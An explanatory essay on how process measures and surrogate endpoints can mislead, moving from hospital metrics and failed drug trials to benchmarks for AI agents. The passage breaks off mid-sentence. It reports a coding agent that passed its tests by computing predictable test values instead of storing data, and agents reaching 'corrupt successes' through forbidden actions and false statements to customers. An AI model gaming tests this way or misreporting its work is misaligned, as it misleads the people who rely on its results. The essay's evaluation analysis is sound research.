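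The opposite error is to credit a treatment with the whole gap in death rates between high- and low-scoring hospitals. Werner and colleagues found that, for most of the heart-attack measures, the gap in one-year death rates was three times what clinical trials would predict. Hospitals that reliably give aspirin probably do other things well too. If a hospital raised only its aspirin score, for example by adding a reminder to the admission form, it might get a third of the benefit that the comparison suggests.

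Poor outcomes can also cause good process scores. Salampessy and colleagues describe a hospital where many patients get infections after surgery, so the doctors follow the antibiotic guidelines more carefully. That year's figures would show an excellent process score and a bad outcome, even though the antibiotics were helping.

### Faster treatment without fewer deaths

Some heart attacks require doctors to reopen a blocked artery with a small balloon. American guidelines recommend doing this within 90 minutes of the patient's arrival. The time from arrival to treatment is called door-to-balloon (D2B) time. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Shows D2B Times for STEMI Have Improved* (2013) describes a study by Menees and colleagues of 96,738 admissions to 515 hospitals. Between 2005–06 and 2008–09, the median time fell from 83 to 67 minutes, and the share of patients treated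 within 90 minutes rose from 59.7% to 83.1%. The risk-adjusted rate of death in hospital went from 5.0% to 4.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers pointed out that door-to-balloon time excludes the delay before the patient reaches the hospital. As hospitals get faster, that delay makes up more of the total time the heart goes without blood. The American College of Cardiology stood by its guideline and replied that quick treatment also preserves heart muscle and quality of life, which a count of deaths doesn't measure.

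Nallamothu, Normand and colleagues (2015) analysed 2005 to 2011 data from the same registry in *Relation between door-to-balloon times and mortality after primary percutaneous coronary intervention*. The median time fell from 86 to 63 minutes, while risk-adjusted deaths in hospital rose from 4.7% to 5.3%. But when they compared individual patients, each ten minutes saved was associated with 8% lower odds of dying. If that relationship were entirely causal and the patients had stayed the same, saving 23 minutes would have reduced deaths from 4.7% to about 3.9%.

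The number of patients receiving the procedure at these hospitals grew by 55%, and Nallamothu and colleagues concluded that this larger, changing group had a rising risk of death that offset the gains from speed. Similarly, if an airline gave its agent harder requests as the agent improved, fewer customers might leave satisfied even though the agent got more steps right.

The figure for individual patients probably overstates the benefit of speed somewhat. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a 2025 review, lists uncertain diagnoses and unstable patients among the causes of delay. Those patients might have died more often even with prompt treatment, so some of the apparent benefit may come from easier cases being treated faster.

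### The four-hour rule for pneumonia

A process measure can also change the care it measures. In 2004, the US national reporting programme began publishing the percentage of pneumonia patients who received their first antibiotic within four hours of arriving at hospital. The previous goal was eight hours.

The score counted only patients who left the hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia, but emergency doctors have to decide whether to give antibiotics before the diagnosis is certain. A hospital could improve its score by seeing patients sooner. It could also improve its score by giving antibiotics to anyone who might have pneumonia, since patients who turned out to have something else did not affect the score.

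Welker and colleagues compared 255 patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis under the eight-hour goal with 293 admitted under the four-hour goal. Under the stricter goal, the odds that a patient met the study's criteria for pneumonia at admission were 39% lower. The emergency doctor and the discharging doctor agreed on the diagnosis in 66.9% of cases, down from 74.5%. The average wait for the first dose fell only slightly, from 167 to 158 minutes. The patients all came from one emergency department in Baltimore, so the result may not hold elsewhere, and NEJM Clinician describes the study as industry-funded.

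A national study found little sign of the problem. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms from 2001 to 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before public reporting began and 11% after, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after. Neither difference was statistically significant. Higher-scoring hospitals differed mainly in seeing all patients sooner, including those without respiratory symptoms.

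The national survey had no information on whether the diagnoses were correct. An increase in false diagnoses could have gone unnoticed only if doctors had also missed about as many real cases. The paper also cites an earlier study of hospitals that received bonuses for good scores, in which higher-scoring hospitals more often gave antibiotics to patients with heart failure or asthma, who did not need them. The bonuses may have caused a distortion that publicity alone did not.

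The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, relaxed the rule anyway in 2007, extending the limit to six hours and letting doctors record that the diagnosis was uncertain. Dale Bratzler, a physician who worked on hospital quality, said in *Antibiotic timeframe now six hours* (2007) that hospitals had been giving antibiotics to patients who did not need them to meet the target. In March 2008 the federal Medicare agency stopped publishing the four-hour results, according to American Medical News (2008). A doctor writing in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Door to Antibiotics Time in Pneumonia* (2008) called the rule "the first truly dangerous measure" of the public-reporting era. The rule clearly created a bad incentive, but the evidence of widespread harm is too weak to support that claim.

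### Grading the records an agent leaves

One way to avoid rewarding the wrong steps is to grade only what the agent leaves behind. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) takes this approach in ThinkingBox-Bench, a benchmark of 507 invented business tasks. The tasks cover online retail, travel bookings, car insurance, a bank's internal IT desk, and IT and HR support at a consulting firm. A language model plays the customer and reveals some details only when the agent asks.

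Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a traveller who wants a quiet hotel room, away from the lifts. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. The run fails because ThinkingBox, like τ-bench, compares the final records with the required ones. It would also fail if the agent added the request but changed something else by mistake.

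Grading the order of the tool calls would cause different errors. A strict test might require the agent to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and then update the support ticket. An agent that opened the ticket first, or skipped a profile it didn't need, would fail despite doing the job. Microsoft therefore uses tool calls mainly to explain a result, although they can affect the grade when a task requires or forbids a particular action. In 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final reply, for example to see whether it warns that the quiet room is not guaranteed.

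Each model attempted every task 20 times. GPT-5.4 passed 65% of its runs and succeeded at least once on 91% of the tasks, but it passed all 20 attempts on only 128 tasks, or 25%. On 45 tasks it never succeeded. Li and colleagues' later results cover models available by September 2026:

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% |
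| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but a company would manage them differently. Opus 5's failures are more concentrated in particular tasks, so the company could send those tasks to its staff. GPT-5.4's failures are spread over more tasks, so it is harder to know in advance when someone should check its work. Results also vary by type of business. The older Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% of its retail runs and 8% of its car-insurance runs.

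Li and colleagues also sorted the failed runs by what had gone wrong. On average across the models, 80% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search that the agent did not recover from. In 10% the agent made a change but left the records wrong, in 7% it left the customer's request unresolved or gave a contradictory answer, and in 3% it never attempted the necessary change. For Claude Opus 5, the first category made up 96% of failures.

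These shares describe the failed runs but do not establish why they failed. Most successful runs on CORE-Bench also contained tool errors, so an error in a failed run may have had nothing to do with the failure. It is better to count only the errors the agent did not recover from, but this count partly repeats the pass-or-fail result, because an agent that recovers fully will usually pass.

### Better steps with mixed results

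Measuring steps and results separately can show whether they improve together. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) did this for eight agents on 342 healthcare tasks, including ordering treatment in a patient's records, handling insurance appeals and reading medical images. Each agent worked in its usual harness and in one with extra support for finding evidence, recovering from errors, respecting permissions and confirming that changes had taken effect. The study scored seven aspects of the process separately from task success, which it reported as the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts.

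Each agent worked in three settings, which gives 24 comparisons. The extra support raised the checking score in 23 of them and task success in 19, but the two gains differed in size. On the administrative tasks, the checking score rose by about 0.30 for both Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code. Qwen's task success rose from 25% to 48%, while Kimi's rose only from 24% to 27%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 0.23 on checking, but its task success fell from 19% to 18%.

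With the extra support, GPT-5.4's intermediate subtask completion and task success moved in opposite directions. On the administrative tasks, its subtask completion rose from 54% to 63%, but its task success fell from 27% to 11%. On the tasks with patient records, its subtask completion fell from 78% to 73% and its task success rose from 33% to 36%.

Giving partial credit for correct steps can rank agents differently from counting completed tasks. For example, two agents might each attempt ten tasks of ten steps. The first completes three tasks and gets four steps right in each of the others, for 58% of all steps. The second completes one task and gets seven steps right in each of the others, for 73%. The second agent gets more steps right but completes a third as many tasks. If the tasks are insurance appeals and a half-finished appeal is worthless, the user should prefer the first agent.

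Process scores can still catch faults that don't show in the final answer. Tang and Wang took clean records of runs and added a single fault to each, such as an unauthorised action or a missing check. They left the final answer unchanged, so a grader looking only at the answers could not have told the faulty runs from the clean ones. They then guessed the type of fault from whichever of the seven scores fell most, with a balanced accuracy of 76%, compared with about 14% for random guessing. The faults were artificial, and real failures are likely to be messier.

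### Good results reached by breaking rules

*Beyond Task Completion* uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct end state by way of a violation. It tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all models from 2025, on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 then read the transcripts as a judge and checked six requirements:

- The agent's actions followed the company's policy.
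- Its statements about the policy were true.
- It reported prices, dates and other data correctly.
- It had done what it told the customer it had done.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

A run counted as a clean success only if it reached the right result and met all six requirements. In symbols, with every term either 0 or 1,

$$U' = U \times \prod_{j=1}^{6} I_j$$

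where $U$ is the benchmark's own verdict and $I_j$ is the verdict on requirement $j$. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi's from 61% to 27% and Mistral's from 68% to 16%. Mistral had been ahead of Kimi and was now behind it. Across the models and both kinds of task, between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. GPT-5 had succeeded four times out of four on 58% of the retail tasks, but it did so cleanly on only 24%.

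The violations in corrupt successes vary widely in seriousness. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes on airline tasks and sorted the violations. Forbidden actions made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Most of the rest were false statements, such as a misquoted rule or an invented flight detail. A traveller who relies on a misquoted rule may lose money, but an airline would usually worry more about an unauthorised refund. The formula gives both violations equal weight, and the researchers suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

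They confirmed about 94 to 95% of the judge's findings in those airline cases, so false alarms were rare. The true rates could still be higher, because rereading flagged runs doesn't reveal violations that the judge missed, and GPT-5 may have judged its own transcripts leniently. The review also found another fault in τ-bench. The simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that approved an action, so the agent couldn't carry it out, and a few runs passed by accident.

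ThinkingBox ignores most of an agent's steps, while *Beyond Task Completion* rejects a run for a single bad one. Both approaches can be right, because steps have different purposes. An agent looks up a customer's profile only to get the booking right, so skipping the lookup does no harm if the agent still changes the correct booking. Asking for consent matters in itself, because the customer is entitled to decide even if they would have said yes.

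An identity check protects against a rare event. If one caller in 500 is an impostor, an agent that never checks identity will still serve the rightful customer 499 times out of 500. If a benchmark includes only honest customers, its results can't show the harm of skipping the check, however many times the evaluator runs it. The evaluator can look for the check in every transcript, or add some impostors and see whether the agent changes other people's reservations for them.

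### A database that stored nothing

An end-to-end test can also fail to check whether the whole system does its job. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an example that computer scientist Ion Stoica gave at a conference. A coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests, but it no longer stored data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each value instead of storing it.

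This test ran the complete program and checked its answers, so testing the components more thoroughly would not have been the obvious remedy. Lorica attributes the failure to two gaps that Stoica and his colleagues identify. A *requirement gap* arises when people leave part of what they want out of the written requirements. Nobody had written that the database must keep whatever its users put in, presumably because it seemed too obvious. The *model gap* is the difference between test conditions and real use, where customers save values that no formula can predict.

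Fixing only the test or only the requirements could have left the other problem in place. With random test values, the agent's trick would have failed, but a program that lost all its data when the computer restarted might still have passed if nobody had asked for the data to survive. A written rule that the database must store its data would have given the agent clearer instructions, but a program that broke the rule would still have passed the old test. Lorica adds that a second agent reviewing the work from the same incomplete requirements could miss the same omission. A programmer who knew what a database was for could have found the problem by looking in the code for the place where it saved a value.

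## Surrogate endpoints that failed in medicine

Randomized trials, unlike comparisons of hospitals, can show whether a treatment that improves a surrogate endpoint, or marker, also helps patients. In several large trials, the treatment improved the marker, but more patients died than in the control group.

Researchers still use surrogate endpoints because trials of survival are slow and large. They can measure every patient's blood pressure within weeks, but most of the information in a survival trial comes from the few patients who die. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer. Counting only deaths or symptomatic disease could have required more than 50,000 men, and counting positive biopsies cut that number to about a third. Each extra year of a trial can also cost a company hundreds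 of millions of dollars, partly because it leaves the company less time with exclusive rights to sell the drug (Institute for Progress, *Proxy Praxis*, 2025).

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets report that these arrhythmias are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of dying from heart problems, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three drugs that suppress them, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for patients with life-threatening or severe arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs, although nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths.

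The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (CAST, 1991) tested this. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the marker had already responded to treatment in every participant. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). This is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. In the final figures, the death rate on the drugs was 2.4 times the rate on placebo, although later accounts often say it tripled.

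Non-fatal problems, including fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and rhythm disturbances, were about equally common in both groups, so they gave the researchers no warning. The researchers continued with moricizine in a second trial, which they also stopped early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a later account of both trials, reports that patients on the drug had too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and that a long-term benefit was unlikely.

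### Raising "good" cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have less coronary heart disease. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, more than 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, with either torcetrapib or a placebo.

*Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) describes torcetrapib's effects on lipids as very favourable. HDL rose by 72%, and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, fell by 25%. But major cardiovascular events rose by 25%, deaths from cardiovascular causes rose by 40%, and deaths from other causes doubled. The risk of death from any cause was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The researchers had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but NEJM Clinician reports that they stopped after a median of 550 days.

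Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mmHg and increased levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Anyone judging the drug only by its effect on cholesterol would have missed both changes.

### Lowering blood sugar

Glycated haemoglobin, or HbA1c, reflects a person's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Among people with diabetes, each additional percentage point is associated with a 12 to 14% higher risk of death. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports on ACCORD, a trial of lowering HbA1c in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Their median HbA1c was 8.1%. Doctors aimed for a level below 6.0% in one randomly chosen group and 7.0 to 7.9% in the other, using whatever drugs suited each patient.

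After a year, median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. If the link between HbA1c and mortality were causal, the 1.1-point gap should have reduced deaths by roughly 13%. Instead, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The risk of death was 22% higher with intensive treatment, or one extra death for every 95 patients treated for three and a half years. The trial's sponsor ended the intensive treatment 17 months early.

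The evidence of harm is weaker than in CAST, because the confidence interval for the extra risk runs from 1% to 46%. Fewer patients in the intensive group had non-fatal heart attacks (3.6% against 4.6%), which was part of what the doctors had hoped for. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* followed most of the survivors and found no lasting difference in deaths from all causes, but the risk of cardiovascular death was still 20% higher in the intensive group.

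### How a marker can mislead

All three markers predicted who would die. Fleming and DeMets argue that this doesn't make a marker a surrogate ("a correlate does not a surrogate make"), because a treatment's effect on the marker also has to predict its effect on the outcome. They give four reasons why it may not. Some of the examples below come from their paper and others from a talk by Fleming in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

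- *The marker is not on the causal path.* Pregnant women with HIV are more likely to infect their babies if they have few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But raising the CD4 count late in pregnancy does not reduce transmission, because the count plays no part in causing it.
- *The marker captures one path of several, and the treatment affects only that one.* An antibiotic may clear resistant bacteria from a patient's gut but leave the same bacteria on the skin, where they can still cause a bloodstream infection.
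- *The treatment works by a path that the marker misses.* Interferon gamma reduced serious infections by 70% in children with a rare immune disorder, with no detectable effect on their cells' ability to kill bacteria. The original plan for the trial was to measure only the cells, which would have made an effective drug look useless.
- *The treatment also affects the outcome by a separate route.* Sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35% in women with osteoporosis, but it made their bones brittle. Women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 on placebo.

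A treatment may fail to help because its marker is off the causal path or captures only one path. But if the treatment kills people, it must do some damage that the marker doesn't register, so Fleming uses CAST as an example of a separate route. This classification is convincing because the drugs suppressed the extra beats and deaths still rose. However, it doesn't identify the route, and the trial's report describes the mechanism as unknown.

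Rader thought that part of torcetrapib's cardiovascular harm probably came from an effect separate from blocking CETP. Patients with larger changes in their blood salts were more likely to die of cardiovascular causes, as expected if aldosterone was responsible. Other CETP inhibitors did not raise blood pressure, and *Safety of anacetrapib in patients* (2010) reported a 94% probability that one of them, anacetrapib, did not share torcetrapib's 25% increase in cardiovascular events. Still, blocking CETP might itself do harm by slowing the return of cholesterol to the liver. Neither explanation easily accounts for the extra deaths from cancer (24 with torcetrapib, 14 without) and infection (9 with, 0 without).

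Torcetrapib may have had no benefit because the amount of HDL in the blood does not affect artery disease at all. Scans in other trials showed that the drug did not slow the progression of the disease. Within ILLUMINATE, the patients on torcetrapib whose HDL rose most had fewer cardiovascular events, which suggests that HDL does matter. But those patients may have differed from the rest in other ways, because the trial did not randomly assign them to a larger rise.

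ACCORD is the hardest of the three to classify. Patients in the intensive group needed medical help for low blood sugar about three times as often (3.1% a year against 1.0%), yet the reviewers thought low blood sugar had probably played a part in only one death in each group. Gerstein and colleagues also examined weight gain and individual drugs, but neither explained the extra deaths. The cause could be a side effect of combining many drugs at high doses, which would be a route separate from blood sugar. Or 6.4% might be too low for these patients. In that case the marker would be on the causal path, but lower would no longer be better, and none of Fleming and DeMets's four reasons quite covers this.

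Some researchers dispute that intensive treatment did harm. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* (Shakiba, Nazemipour and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed ACCORD to account for patients who switched treatments, and estimated that intensive therapy reduced the risk of death by 36%. However, it defined intensive therapy as taking two or more glucose-lowering drugs. A patient in the standard group who took two drugs and had an HbA1c of 7.5% was within that group's target, but the reanalysis counted that patient as having switched. The estimate therefore concerns the number of drugs rather than the HbA1c target. It also assumes that everything that influenced both treatment and survival was measured, so it is a weak reason to set aside the randomized comparison of targets.

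### Markers that earned their place

Blood pressure is the best-known successful surrogate endpoint. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, explains that lowering it gives a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had amply shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes. Companies therefore only had to show that a new hypertension drug lowered blood pressure. In one of the early large studies, a treatment programme that began with diuretics reduced deaths by 17% among people with mildly raised pressure.

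Three years later, Fleming and DeMets were still cautious. They accepted blood pressure as a surrogate for low-dose diuretics. But two newer classes of drug, ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers, made up nearly half of treatment, and no completed trial had measured their effect on heart attacks or deaths in ordinary patients with high blood pressure. By 2020 there was more evidence, and *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, cites blood pressure as a properly validated surrogate for trials of drugs that lower it.

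HIV researchers used the CD4 count as a marker before they had a better one. Fleming and DeMets reviewed 16 major trials that used it. The count improved significantly in seven of the eight trials where treatment delayed AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight where treatment did not. It therefore matched the clinical outcome in nine of the 16 trials, hardly better than chance. In the Concorde trial, early treatment with zidovudine kept CD4 counts higher, but 95 patients died in the early-treatment group and 76 in the group that waited for symptoms.

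Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, has a better record. In 2011 Fleming thought it was "probably" a reliable guide to AIDS and death, provided a drug kept the virus undetectable for a year in patients with very low CD4 counts. The duration matters because early protease inhibitors, a class of HIV drugs, had lowered viral load substantially but only briefly. Even a large improvement may do little for a decades-long disease if it lasts only a month.

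Good surrogates also affect which treatments companies try to develop. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA relied on surrogates for 92% of approvals in blood cancers and 53% in solid tumours. The two groups differ in other ways, so the faster trials that surrogates allow may explain only part of the gap. The study estimated that shortening the wait for a product by a year raised investment by 7 to 23%.

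The most reliable surrogate endpoints are often the least useful. Fleming gives the example of recurrence after colon cancer surgery. A meta-analysis of 18 randomized trials found that drugs improved survival in proportion to how much they delayed or prevented recurrence. But recurrence comes so soon before death that using it as the endpoint saves only a modest amount of time.

### What regulators accept

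The FDA distinguishes validated surrogates, which can support full approval, from surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, it began allowing accelerated approval based on the weaker kind, provided the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. This lets patients with a fatal disease try a promising drug early, but some of them take drugs that don't work.

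In 2021, the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that clears amyloid plaques from the brain. Large trials of other treatments had already shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow mental decline. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, Medicare restricted coverage, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug.

The FDA also publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, objects that the table omits the strength of the evidence for each one, and that companies treat a listing as permission to use the marker. A 2024 review cited by the Institute for Progress looked at 37 markers used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, it found no published meta-analysis linking a treatment's effect on the marker to its effect on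 patients. Of the other 15, only three had consistently strong associations.

The other 34 markers may still be useful, since the FDA has said that it also considers biological evidence and its own unpublished analyses. But a doctor reading the table can't tell the three strong markers from the rest. The memo reports similarly weak evidence for cancer markers, with only one of 15 FDA validation studies finding a strong correlation with survival.

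Even a large meta-analysis may not settle whether a surrogate endpoint is valid. All 26 diabetes trials that led to FDA approvals between 2003 and 2012 used HbA1c as their main measure. *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?* (Baechle, Scherler and colleagues, 2022) combined 205 trials, found almost no correlation between a treatment's effect on HbA1c and its effect on deaths, and concluded that HbA1c is not a valid surrogate for mortality. But half of the trials lasted 26 weeks or less, and the 346 comparisons included only 361 deaths, about one each, so the analysis could easily miss a benefit that takes years to appear. The data don't support using HbA1c to predict deaths, but they are also poor evidence that lowering it never helps.

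A 2016 law created a stricter process that lets the FDA qualify a marker for use by any company if evidence from many randomized trials supports it. On December 19, 2025, the FDA qualified bone density for osteoporosis trials. The researchers behind the application had started in 2013, even though trials had already been measuring bone density for decades. The Institute for Progress complains that new markers face this long process while old ones stay in use without an audit.

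### One marker, different treatments

Doctors misjudged fluoride because they relied on bone density. The qualification of bone density as a surrogate endpoint doesn't contradict the fluoride trial, because a drug can increase the amount of bone without making it brittle. Someone testing a drug that builds bone in a new way would still have good reason to count fractures.

Whether lowering cholesterol reduces deaths also depends on the treatment. Fleming and DeMets describe a meta-analysis of 50 trials of early methods, including diets, hormones and older drugs, which lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and overall mortality rose by 1%. In a later trial, the statin simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and deaths by 30%. Further statin trials made cholesterol look like a reliable surrogate, until torcetrapib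 lowered LDL cholesterol by a similar percentage and more patients died. Fleming calls this a problem of "bridging", which means applying a surrogate validated with some treatments to one that works differently.

Tumour shrinkage has been an unreliable surrogate for survival in trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. Patients whose tumours shrink on these drugs live longer than patients whose tumours don't. But across 24 trials that DeMets and colleagues discuss, the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57. They suggest that short-term shrinkage misses these drugs' longer-term effects, so experience with chemotherapy is a poor guide to how well shrinkage predicts survival here. A surrogate's reliability also depends on the disease. The time before a cancer grows or the patient dies predicts survival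 well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer.

Researchers validate a marker only for a specific class of interventions, and even a class can be too broad. For example, the drugs torcetrapib and anacetrapib both block the protein CETP, but only torcetrapib raised blood pressure.

An airline that tests its agent's tool calls has to decide which changes to the agent belong to the same class. Suppose it has edited the agent's prompt many times, and customers complained less whenever the share of correct tool calls rose. That is good evidence for judging the next prompt edit by its tool calls, but much weaker evidence for judging a new model that way, because the new model might make every call correctly and still promise customers refunds that the airline doesn't give.

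## When a test score can stand in for a real outcome

Statisticians have worked out the conditions a trial must meet before it can rely on a surrogate endpoint alone. The same conditions apply to an airline that releases a new version of its agent because that version scored higher on a test.

### Prentice's criterion

Two years before the main report on CAST, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for an outcome if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate, $T$ for the true outcome and $f$ for a probability distribution. The main condition is then

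$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$$

Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment the patient received must not help them predict the outcome. If blood pressure met this condition for two drugs, patients with the same pressure would have the same risk of a stroke whichever drug they took. The condition rules out treatments that affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the drugs in CAST did. Prentice also required the surrogate to be related to the outcome. The definition applies only to the treatments being compared, so blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for blood-pressure drugs but probably not for cholesterol drugs.

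Even a sensible surrogate has trouble meeting the condition. Prentice discussed using diagnoses of "advanced" breast cancer in place of deaths in mammography trials. The category would have to be broad enough that cancers outside it almost never killed anyone, but narrow enough that women inside it died at the same rate whether or not they had been screened. Widening the category to meet the first requirement makes it harder to meet the second. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea.

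Checking the condition in a single trial is also difficult, as Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) explain in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. In practice, the check requires a treatment with a clear effect on the outcome, but researchers who have already found that effect no longer need a surrogate in that trial. They must then show that the treatment has no remaining effect after they adjust for the surrogate, and a statistical test can miss a remaining effect because the trial had too few patients.

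An earlier proposal was to estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. If $\beta$ is the treatment's effect on the outcome and $\beta_S$ is the effect after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion is $1 - \beta_S/\beta$. Buyse and colleagues calculated it for two large trials in ovarian cancer, with the time until the disease progressed as a surrogate for survival. They got 134%, because adjusting for the surrogate reversed the sign of the effect. In a trial for an eye disease the estimate was 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from −19% to 141%, which includes both none of the effect and all of it.

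### Evidence from many trials

A single trial provides only one pair of effects, one on the stand-in measure and one on the real outcome. In the ovarian cancer trials, the treatment's effect on survival was 0.65 times its effect on progression. Anyone using that ratio to predict another drug's effect on survival has to assume that the two effects are proportional across drugs. Progression and survival had a correlation of 0.94 among the patients, but that doesn't show how closely treatments' effects on the two are related.

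Buyse and colleagues' solution was to treat each trial as a data point. If the treatment in trial $i$ changes the surrogate by $\alpha_i$ and the outcome by $\beta_i$, the simplest version of their model is

$$\beta_i = a + b\,\alpha_i + \text{error}_i$$

Trial-level surrogacy is the degree to which $\alpha_i$ predicts $\beta_i$, usually measured by $R^2$, the share of variance explained. A value near 1 means researchers can predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate, provided the new treatment resembles the old ones. The method needs a lot of data. Four ovarian cancer trials were too few, so Buyse and colleagues split the two larger ones by hospital to get 50 units, some with as few as two patients.

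This approach makes it easier to see how a treatment can improve a score and still do harm. Say that for one kind of change to the airline's agent,

$$\text{effect on outcome} = 0.5 \times \text{effect on score} - 3$$

In that case, a change that raises the score by 4 points lowers the outcome by 1, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. The −3 is a direct effect on customers that bypasses the score. For example, the new version might answer more accurately but take so long that some customers give up.

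A score can still be useful when a direct effect violates Prentice's criterion. If the direct effect were −3 for every change, the airline would learn this from past changes and could release only changes that raised the score by more than 6 points. The score would then predict the outcome perfectly. Direct effects are dangerous when they differ from one change to the next, because the airline can't allow for an effect it has never measured.

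A score can also meet Prentice's criterion every time and still be useless for choosing between changes. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, proves that neither property implies the other. Suppose the score is the length of the agent's replies. One change lengthens them with an explanation of the fare, which customers like, and another lengthens them with a legal disclaimer, which they don't. In both cases, length might account for the whole effect on satisfaction, as Prentice requires. But if a third change also lengthened the replies, the airline couldn't tell from the score whether to release it.

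Past trials are a guide only if the next one follows the same pattern. Hsiao and Parast (2026) relax this assumption in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*. They use completed studies to estimate how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome varies, simulate many versions of it for a new study, and count how often the treatment turns out harmful. This gives an estimated probability of the paradox, which is more useful for decisions than a verdict that the surrogate is valid or invalid. The estimate can't account for a kind of harm that didn't occur in any of the earlier studies.

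### Ship, drop or test

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies trial-level surrogacy to software by treating each change to an AI system, such as a new prompt, retrieval method or model, as a trial. Each change has one effect on the test score and another on the outcome. A company can measure the effect on the outcome with an A/B test, a randomized comparison of the old and new versions on live users. In Schultzberg's running example, the test score comes from a language model that grades whether a support agent's replies resolve the ticket correctly. The outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a hand-off to staff or a second contact within seven days.

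Companies usually validate such a score by checking that the judge agrees with human graders. This check is useful, but it is evidence about individual replies, and the company has to decide whether to make a change to the system. Even if the judge and the graders agreed on every reply, a change could make the replies more correct but so long that customers stopped reading and wrote in again. It is also not enough for a benchmark to rank different models in the same order as human raters, because the gaps between models may be much larger than the effect of a prompt edit.

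The company therefore needs a log of past changes of the same kind, each with its effect on the score and its result in an A/B test. From this log it estimates the risk attached to each possible score and applies a rule with three results:

- *Ship* the change without an A/B test if the chance that it fails to improve the outcome is at most some limit, such as 10%.
- *Drop* it if the chance that it improves the outcome is at most 10%.
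- Run an A/B test on everything else.

The first difficulty is that both columns of the log contain noise. In Schultzberg's example, the true effects on the score vary between changes with a variance of 4, and measurement error adds 1. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09, and the error of a typical A/B test adds another 0.09. If the true $R^2$ is 0.6, the company will see

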